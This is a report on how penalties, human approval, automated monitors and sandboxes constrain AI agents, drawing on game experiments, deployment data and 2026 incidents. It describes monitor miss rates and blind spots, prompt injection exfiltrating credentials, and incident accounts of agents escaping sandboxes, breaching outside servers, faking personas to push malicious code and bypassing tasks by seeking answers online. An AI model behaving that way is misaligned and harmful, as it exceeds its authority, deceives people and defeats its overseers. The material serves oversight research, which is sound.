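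Agents can also accept penalties in advance by signing a contract. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four games in which each player does better by being selfish, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if all are selfish. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

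Suppose both players now sign a contract under which anyone who defects must give the other player 2 points. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, while cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 point because the two transfers cancel out, while cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2. A selfish player should therefore cooperate whatever the other does.

Agents in *CoopEval* proposed such contracts themselves and voted on them, and the game enforced the winning one if the players accepted it. The prompt told each agent to maximise its own points. On a scale where 0% is the outcome if everyone defects and 100% is the outcome if everyone cooperates, the average results were:

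| Arrangement | Share of the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|
| No arrangement | 7% |
| Reputation, with new partners each round | 23–32% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that plays on behalf of those who delegate to it | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

The newer models nearly always defected when nothing discouraged it, and most agents cited their own payoff among the reasons for their choices under the arrangements. That is how Becker's offender would behave, and it suggests that several recent models can weigh a penalty when the prompt makes points their goal and the penalty is certain. GPT-4o, an older model, gained much less than average from both contracts and mediation.

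Merely describing a punishment can have a similar effect. In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models play 10,000 fictional people with realistic ages, incomes and backgrounds. Each character faced one decision about shoplifting, a bar fight or paid sex, with two legal options and one illegal one. The researchers varied what the character believed about the punishment on a scale from 0 to 5. In their simulation of one developed country with Qwen2.5-72B, crime rose sharply when characters were told that people rarely got into trouble, and dropped to zero at level 3, "serious consequences likely".

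No one was punished in that experiment. The model was predicting how a person would behave, and its training data contains plenty of text about people trying to avoid prison. The result is better evidence of what the model has learned about human deterrence than of how it would respond to a penalty of its own.

A smaller simulation by Wang and colleagues is closer to the problem of controlling agents. An agent running a company tried to maximise profit at the expense of three workers. When new laws raised the fine for one form of exploitation, the company switched to another that the law did not yet cover. The fine changed the company's behaviour but did not necessarily benefit the workers. Agents in CoordX World similarly moved from intimidation to punching when software enforced the limit.

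### When agents have to punish one another

Automatic fines are expensive to set up, so some researchers have left enforcement to the agents. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) placed 18 agents running DeepSeek-V3 in a marketplace for 200 rounds. Each agent produced one good and had to trade for the other two. It could cheat by accepting a delivery and sending nothing back. The researchers also added programs that always cheated, starting with 4 after round 50 and reaching 16 by the end.

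They ran the market once under each of eight sets of rules. The scores are the average benefit to an honest agent over the whole run:

| Rules | Score |
|---|---|
| Mediator that guarantees a trade if both sides use it | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop trading partners | 1,352 |
| Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
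| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Court with a filing fee | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish others | 685 |

Preventing cheating served honest agents better than punishing it. When Ng and Shen replaced the simple cheats with language-model agents and repeatedly improved the agents' instructions, the most damaging attack lowered the mediator's score by only 13%.

The low scores for punishment are harder to interpret. The added cheats followed fixed code, so no penalty could have deterred them. Punishing also lowers the score directly, because an agent gives up 1 point to take 3 from another, which destroys 4 points in total. A market with harsh punishment and little cheating could therefore score badly. Ng and Shen explain the result by saying that agents avoided using their own points to punish and left it to others. But agents that ignored the option to punish should have scored about as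 well as those with communication only. In the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived, the agents with punishment scored 189, compared with 318 for those with communication only. Something else probably lowered the score, and a single run is not enough to identify it.

Contracts did much worse here than in *CoopEval*. The penalty for breach was 6 points, twice the value of one traded unit, yet agents broke 21% of the contracts that came due. With contracts, they completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only communicate. Each contract required a proposal, a review and two signatures, and honest agents gained little from a penalty they never expected to incur.

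Whether agents choose a system of sanctions seems to depend on the model. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a game for 15 rounds. Before each round, every agent chose between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and a group without sanctions. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and could keep them or put them in a common pot, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. Each token an agent spent on punishment removed three from the agent it punished.

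If all seven agents joined the same group, an agent that kept all its tokens would end up with about 15 more than if it had contributed them all. If each of the other six agents then spent one token to punish it, it would lose 18, more than it had gained. Llama 3.3 70B nearly always chose the group with sanctions and contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as people in an earlier experiment. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, chose that group 28% of the time and contributed 5.4 tokens.

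The Llama agents hardly punished anyone, so their cooperation should not be credited to punishment. They handed out 0.06 punishments for every reward, whereas people in the earlier experiment handed out 1.66. The agents may have been inclined to cooperate anyway. Another model, o3-mini at its medium setting, always joined the group with sanctions but kept contributing about half of its tokens.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that adding costly punishment to a similar four-player game did not increase cooperation for models of any size tested. Some agents punished the most generous player from the first round, whereas the 32-billion-parameter model tended to punish those who gave little. A preliminary study, *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), suggests that exact figures matter. When the prompt did not specify the cost of punishment,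 defectors soon took over the population, but when it stated a high cost, all the agents came to cooperate.

An older experiment, now mainly of historical interest, gave early evidence that the effect of penalties differs between models. In December 2024, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) reported in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* on groups of 12 agents that could donate resources to one another, with each donation worth twice as much to the recipient. After each generation of 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and new agents could learn from their strategies. The experiment ran for ten generations. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents scored higher when they could spend resources to punish others, but groups of GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash agents did not.

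### False reports as a weapon

A penalty gives agents a reason to behave, but also a way to harm their rivals. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied this in simulations where agents competed to market products, attract chatbot users or catch fish. Half of the agents in each simulation were meant to follow the rules and half were bad actors. Some bad actors were told to win at all costs. Others ran on a version of Qwen3-Next-80B that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations.

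The simplest system immediately removed any agent that was reported. The trained bad actors soon used this against their competitors. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, they filed many false reports, and the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the bad actors reported mostly real offenders, presumably because overfishing by others reduced their own catch.

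Having a small model check each report helped in all twelve combinations of simulation and bad actor. But agents could still file false reports without being penalised. Removing anyone whose report failed the check worked well against agents with explicit instructions to abuse the system, but it also removed good agents that had made an honest mistake. In one setting, this removal rule did worse than removing agents at random.

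Ye and Steinhardt's most consistent system gives each agent a reliability score:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of valid reports an agent has filed, f is the number of false ones, and k sets how heavily false reports count. Every agent starts with a score of 67%. If k is 3, one false report lowers its score to 33% and a second to 17%. The system checks an accused agent only when the scores behind the reports against it add up to at least 67%. A newcomer can therefore trigger a check alone, while an agent with two false reports needs support from others or must keep reporting. Because the penalty escalates, an agent cannot protect its score for long by mixing true reports with false ones.

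The researchers compared how well each system removed bad agents while keeping good ones, on a scale where 1 means no better than chance. With the trained bad actors, the results were:

| Simulation | Remove everyone reported | Check every report | Escalating reliability penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 1.33 | 1.89 | 2.76 |
| Chatbots | 1.10 | 1.89 | 2.39 |
| Fishing | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.47 |

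The escalating system ranked first or second among the five systems in eleven of the twelve combinations. It did so by reducing a false reporter's influence, which works whether or not the reporter cares about its score. Removal also works regardless of what the agent cares about, because a removed agent cannot offend again. The experiment did not measure whether any agent changed its behaviour to avoid a penalty.

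### Why the results differ

The experiments with the clearest effects had penalties that were large, nearly automatic and aimed at something the prompt told the agent to want:

| Experiment | Penalty | What the prompt asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyland-Wood and colleagues | Expected cost of 34 to 69 points for a gain of 80 | Conflict, in Anchor's case | No visible effect on Anchor |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Automatic fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit | Profit | Severe collusion fell from 50% to 5.6% of runs |
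| Tewolde and colleagues | Automatic payments that the agents chose | Points | Gains from cooperation rose from 7% to 80% |
| Ng and Shen | 3 points, if another agent spent 1 | Points | Honest agents did worse than without sanctions |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | 3 tokens, if another agent spent 1 | No stated goal | Cooperation varied widely by model |

The choice of model matters, but it probably does not explain Anchor. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also used a Grok model, and average collusion between two Grok-4 Fast agents fell by about half under their fines. The versions differ, so this is only suggestive, but Grok models do not seem generally unresponsive to penalties.

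Anchor's instructions are a better explanation. A fine reduces the profit that a simulated firm is supposed to maximise, but it does not reduce conflict, so an agent that seeks conflict can read about its sanction, understand it and carry on. This fits Lemley and Casey's argument that a penalty deters a robot only if the robot's programming takes the penalty into account, because much of the programming in these experiments came from the prompt.

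The penalty also has to be in the agent's context, the text the model receives before it acts. The firms saw their status before every round, and the characters in *Law in Silico* read about the punishment just before deciding. An agent that starts a new session with no record of its last sanction has only the general rule to act on. But having the penalty in context is not enough, since Anchor's context also included its sanctions.

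Finally, the penalty has to exceed the gain, even after allowing for the chance of escaping punishment. CoordX World did not meet this condition, so its result fits both Becker's theory and the view that agents are indifferent to punishment. Telling the two apart would require running the town again with a penalty of perhaps 500 points and more than one kind of criminal.

### From games to deployed agents

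An ordinary coding agent has no Influence, profit or tokens to lose. If its operator wrote that it would lose 500 points for touching the production database, the agent might well stay away, but perhaps only because it understood that the operator did not want the database touched. This is hard to distinguish from deterrence in the games, because the agent can infer from every stated penalty that somebody disapproves. The difference matters when the agent has a strong reason to break the rule or concludes that nobody is watching.

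Models may also treat these experiments as games and behave differently in real work. Hyland-Wood and colleagues do not count Anchor's crimes as a failure of the model, because they were moves in a simulation. A model that punches a fictional neighbour might never delete a customer's records, and one that cooperates for points might still take a forbidden shortcut to finish a real task. The crime and cooperation rates in these experiments are therefore poor estimates of how deployed agents behave.

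Refusal is also easier in a game. CoordX World had four tools whose use was always a crime, so a short list was enough to block them. The agent in the database example needs the delete command for its job, so its operator has to restrict which databases the agent can change instead of banning the command.

The games are more informative about weaknesses in enforcement, because these do not depend on the exact value of a point. They include false reports, attacks on those who report, a dishonest host and a switch to another offence. A company that let its agents report one another, for example, would have good reason to check the reports before suspending any agent.

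A more realistic experiment would give agents ordinary work with a tempting but forbidden shortcut, such as using a password they were not given. Some agents would see only the rule, while others would also see a penalty, which could be smaller or larger than the benefit of finishing the task. If the rule alone worked as well as the rule with a large penalty, the agents would be following the instruction rather than responding to the penalty. The researchers would also have to vary the chance of detection and look for altered logs, because agents may respond to a penalty by hiding what they did.

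## What data from deployed agents shows about approval and monitoring

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how people and automated reviewers supervise coding agents in ordinary work. These figures do not depend on the artificial rewards of simulated towns and markets, but they mostly record which actions were approved and seldom whether approving them was a mistake.

### Why people approve almost everything

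*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, compared with about 93% in Anthropic's earlier data. The company suspects approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after answering many similar requests. An engineer who has already approved forty harmless commands expects the next one to be harmless too.

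The approval rate alone does not prove that users have stopped paying attention. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that an automated reviewer, which cannot get tired, approved 99.1% of the requests it received from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, inside the company. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans it presents, which suggests that they read some things carefully, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

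A better test is to show people commands known to be dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those after 50 or more requests.

This is fairly direct evidence of approval fatigue, although people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner, which may explain part of the decline. The testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, so an engineer working on a live database might do better. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which normally makes people more careful.

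Paying attention to approval requests is not always enough, because a request may show little about what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script does not show what is in the script.

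For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely these people checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The participants explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the task. Rules they wrote in advance blocked less overstepping than either individual approvals or an automated reviewer.

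### Asking less often

One remedy is for agents to request approval less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use. Suppose an agent would otherwise make 100 requests, and the only dangerous one is for something outside the project folder. With the sandbox, the user would answer 16 requests, including the dangerous one. Its share would rise from 1% to about 6%, giving the user more reason to read each request. But the 84% figure measures the drop in interruptions, and it does not show whether users caught more dangerous commands.

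Many users have found less careful ways to avoid approval requests. By mid-2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had switched off permission checks at some point or told it not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python" without approval, which covers almost anything the agent might write. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because users may approve out of fatigue.

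Requiring approval for everything also defeats much of the purpose of an agent. Mehta and Agarwal, the Microsoft engineers who redesigned Azure SRE Agent, point out that a person who has to approve every meaningful action is still operating the system "one click at a time". They would keep human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences.

### How reviewers change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share is over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between its starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work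 and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of how much harm users prevent. In about 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because the user already had enough help. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. An interruption can stop a long job that is going wrong, but a command that deletes a table may finish before anyone reacts.

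An independent study, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient generally.

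Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who simply trusted the agents more would still inspect the code as closely as before. But reviewers usually comment to point out a problem, so better code would also draw fewer comments. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, so they acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the extra approvals were deserved.

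The typical wait for a review also grew, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to a longer queue rather than slower reading. The wait is only an inconvenience for unreleased code, but if the agent has already acted, the damage can continue during the wait.

### What auto mode's rates rest on

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, Claude Code's model judge, the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains where the judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate come from.

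It wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a rate measured on 10,000 actions by agents working for the company's employees. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. About nine of them got through, and a sample that small is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the sample leaves out anything that nobody noticed.

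Auto mode first applies a quick filter, and a model then reasons at more length about the actions the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The second stage cuts the share of harmless actions blocked to about 0.4% by allowing most of what the filter flagged, including some overeager actions.

Even with so few false alarms, most alarms can be false if overeager actions are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are overeager. Auto mode catches about 8, lets 2 through and stops 40 harmless actions, so only about one block in six is justified. The proportion depends heavily on how often the agent oversteps:

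| Overeager actions in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

The number of blocks is weak evidence that a monitor is useful. About 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block, which Anthropic presents as a sign that auto mode is "doing real work". But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 actions, all harmless, would still have about a 10% chance of including a block.

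False alarms disrupt work little in auto mode, because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to continue. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. But this also gives a persistent agent several chances to get past the judge. If each of three attempts had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since the judge is likely to give similar attempts the same verdict.

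In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In the database example, the judge might correctly identify that a command deletes production tables, but treat the request to "clean up the database" as permission.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on this kind of ambiguity. The study used 128 requests with a clear goal but an unclear scope or level of risk, which led to 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, partly because it does not check edits to files inside the project, which made up more than a third of all actions. Among the 160 actions it did check, it still missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

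Ji and colleagues do not regard their result as contradicting the 17%, because they deliberately chose hard cases. Eckhardt and Lee's model of uneven difficulty allows for both, since a tolerable average can conceal a group of actions that a safeguard nearly always misses. Anthropic has since given the judge more information about the agent's surroundings, after the AI safety company Apollo Research tested it with synthetic attacks. The share of those attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The published miss rates vary accordingly:

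| What auto mode had to stop | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Real overeager actions at Anthropic | 17% |
| Generated attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Ambiguous actions (Ji and colleagues) | 81% |
| Dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% |
| Apollo's attacks, after the improvements | 7% |

### A person and a judge together

The tester study also shows how much a person adds to a judge, because auto mode reviewed the same 1,053 dangerous commands. Anthropic's totals imply the following split:

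| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode alone let through 116 commands (11.0%), and adding the testers reduced this to 110 (10.4%). If the testers' misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. They caught 6, so the commands that auto mode missed seem to have been somewhat harder for people too. Having a person read every request therefore adds very little here, although someone with only a few requests to consider might do better.

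Anthropic compared real-world sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model classified 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. The comparison favours auto mode, but it covers only flagged sessions, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

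### OpenAI's automated reviewer

Codex combines a sandbox with a model judge that reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the judge, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. If a person needed ten seconds for each request, reviewing all 720 would take two hours, while answering three would take half a minute.

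The snapshot does not show how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful. Ordinary work contains too few dangerous actions to measure how many the judge misses, so Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases. The judge refused 90.3% of the overeager actions and 99.3% of the prompt injections in three serious categories.

Results were worse in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the automated reviewer. The attacks and the model differed from those in OpenAI's own test, and OpenAI has since updated the reviewer. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, but their average attack success rate was only 0.09% without it, so the test provides little evidence of auto mode's effect.

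When OpenAI trained a model to review its programmers' code, it also chose to catch slightly fewer problems in exchange for fewer false alarms, because it expected people to bypass a slow or noisy safeguard. A monitor that misses more problems can prevent more harm than a stricter one that people switch off.

### Four weaknesses that NVIDIA kept finding

NVIDIA has a red team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* summarises six months of its assessments, mostly of agents that people use through a chat window. The agents that the team could exploit typically shared four weaknesses:

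- They did not restrict who could use them. Several held individual users' credentials but answered anyone with access to the company's internal network.
- They had tools that could run arbitrary code.
- They had no egress control.
- They kept passwords and other secrets where the agent could read them.

The first weakness was the most common. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to attack, and egress controls made attacks slower and less reliable. But egress controls did not protect secrets the agent could read, because the team could often get the agent to reveal them in the chat.

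NVIDIA also reports that attackers routinely get past written instructions and model judges, and recommends deterministic safeguards as the first line of defence. This is compatible with auto mode's 83% success rate against overeager actions, because an overeager agent is trying to be helpful, whereas a red team changes its approach until something works. NVIDIA offers a sandbox product of its own. It also gives no counts of agents or attempts, so its account cannot show how common each weakness is.

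### Isolation hides the agent

The local virtual machine that contains Claude Cowork's code also hides it from the customer's security software, which can delay the response to a problem. Suppose the agent starts overwriting hundreds of files in a shared folder. Security software might notice and stop a script doing this directly on the computer, but when the script runs in the virtual machine, administrators may have to find the problem in exported logs. If they exported the logs every hour, half an hour would pass on average before anyone could notice damage that took the agent seconds.

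Logs may not reveal that a prompt injection has made an agent leak data. Anthropic's engineers warn that if the data leaves through a permitted service, the log will contain only a successful, authorised request. They prefer to inspect tool results before the model reads them, even though this causes some delay. Customers still cannot monitor Cowork's newer remote sessions with their own security software, because those sessions run on Anthropic's servers.

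Codex has a similar blind spot by design, because its judge never reviews actions inside the sandbox. These were 93% of all actions in OpenAI's snapshot. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm there or make a request that looks innocent, and they recommend adding other kinds of monitoring. The operator can also monitor the systems the agent acts on. For example, a production database can log every deletion, even if nobody can observe the virtual machine that sent the command.

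### Harm that nobody noticed

Anthropic also estimated how much supervision agents receive across its customers' products, using nearly a million actions. It found that 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower for the most complex tasks (67% of actions) than for the simplest (87%).

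Claude classified each action from its context, and it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. It also could not tell whether an action was real or part of a test, or whether a customer had further checks elsewhere. Even if the 0.8% figure is right, the sample contains about 8,000 irreversible actions, and the data do not show how many were mistakes.

No company can directly count the harmful actions that it failed to notice, or say how long they went unnoticed. It could try to estimate the number by comparing two reviewers, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. If the reviewers' catches are independent:

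total harmful actions ≈ (caught by the first × caught by the second) / caught by both

In Anthropic's tester study, this gives an estimated total of 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978 commands. The testers and auto mode caught 943 different commands between them, so an operator who knew only what they had caught would conclude that about 35 had escaped, when in fact 110 had. The testers and auto mode missed the same commands only a little more often than chance would predict, but that was enough for the estimate to leave out two-thirds of the commands that escaped.

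Anthropic knew the true number because it had planted the commands. Other operators could do the same by occasionally inserting harmless imitations of dangerous requests into their reviewers' normal work. They could then measure how often their own staff and monitors miss such requests, at least for the kinds of harm the operators thought to imitate.

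## What incident reports show about which layers fail

Incident reports cover some dangers that operators did not think to test their safeguards against. The most detailed reports on AI agents concern flaws in Anthropic's products and a series of tests in 2026 in which agents attacked real companies and people. In most of those tests, the organisers had deliberately switched off some safeguards, so the results are a poor guide to how often ordinary agents do harm. They are more useful for finding out which safeguards fail together and who notices the failures.

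### Three failures in Anthropic's products

Before Claude Code works in a new project folder, it asks the developer whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic learned of three flaws that let a malicious project's contents take effect before the developer had answered. In the clearest case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, before asking for consent. It now reads such settings only after the developer agrees.

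Another flaw affected Claude Cowork, whose egress control lets the agent contact only approved destinations. One of these is Anthropic's online service, which Cowork needs to run. Someone outside the company reported that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude send a user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The egress control checked where the data was going but not whose account would receive it. Anthropic now rejects requests to the service unless they carry the session's own token. Its engineers concluded that approving a destination lets the agent use every function available there, including file uploads.

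The third failure came in an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine work, and the employee ran it in Claude Code. One step told the agent to send the employee's login credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions.

Training and monitoring gave little protection because both rely on what the user wants, and the request came from the user. Deceiving one person was therefore enough to defeat several safeguards. Anthropic's engineers think a human contractor would have followed the same instructions, and that only limits on file access and outgoing data would have helped. The exercise also risked spreading the prompt to internal agents. When employees discussed it in the company's chat system, someone pointed out that some of these agents read the messages, so the team added a marker to detect whether an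 agent picked up the prompt.

The engineers' main lesson is that the software a company builds itself is often its weakest layer. The standard components that isolate Claude were reliable, but the custom proxy that enforced the list of approved destinations failed. Well-resourced attackers have been testing the standard components since long before AI agents existed. But this is one company's experience with a few failures, and OpenAI's experience later in 2026 was different.

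### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could find and exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access and obtained software through an internal package server. OpenAI had switched off its filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability. The agents also lacked the instructions and the automated reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products.

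Some agents looked for the answers online instead of solving the problems as intended. They exploited flaws in the package server to reach the internet, and guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the solutions. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

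OpenAI had several warnings:

- **Late May.** Agents used the package server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team observed some forbidden internet access and saw an agent using the server to exchange notes with other agents.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to the evaluation but advised that they did not need to stop it.
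- **5 July.** After the server crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed the tests on 7 July.
- **8 July.** Agents began using a different flaw in the same server to reach the internet again.

OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and later recovered records of about 17,600 actions, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI received another alert on 19 July and connected its agents to the breach the next day, nine days after they entered.

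The monitor raised an alert on 27 June, but the response to it failed. A test that counts every alert as a catch would count this one, but Yang's strict count would record a miss because it requires something to stop the action.

The network control blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet on 9 July, but the agent then went through the package server. Unlike Anthropic's proxy, that server was a commercial product from another company. This suggests that established software isn't enough if its makers never designed it to contain a hostile program. A component's past record is also less reassuring when agents can find new flaws in it.

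Some of the tasks seem to have encouraged the agents to look for a way out. The 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Removing impossible tasks might therefore have prevented many of the attempts, although harder tasks also gave the agents more time to explore.

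OpenAI removed the package server from this research environment and initially blocked all outgoing connections. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the internal model. It is adding a second, separate layer of network isolation and a tool for halting evaluations quickly. In preliminary experiments, its production software and instructions cut attempts to compromise infrastructure by more than 99%. Its automated reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. The agents in those runs had never faced the reviewer, so the tests do not show whether the agents would have found a way around it.

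### The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* summarises the case (INC-2026-07-28-01). AISI had asked agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, in 122 test runs with seven models. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems.

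In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but concluded that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance.

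The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation itself. The agents never tried to break out of the virtual machines, so the incident did little to test that layer.

The instructions did not forbid the agents from deceiving people or misusing the internet, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models trained to behave well. Errors in some prompts also made the task appear impossible within its limits. But Mythos 5 sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed for the intended solution.

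AISI is introducing finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task is solvable. It had also scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Two further investigations appeared on 23 October. In one, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser extent.

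Anthropic conducted the other investigation. Newer models behaved better when the investigators replayed the incident, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Better training may have made the models more careful, or they may have recognised the test. Only the first explanation would give an operator much reason to expect better behaviour in real work. AISI (2026) holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

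### Tests that should have been offline

Anthropic had meanwhile found four incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations, all in tests built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As usual in such tests, the filters against cyberattacks were off.

The consequences were more serious than in AISI's case. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' systems but stopped once it identified them as real. It may have stopped by chance, because it usually continued when Anthropic reran the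 episode from various points. The fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

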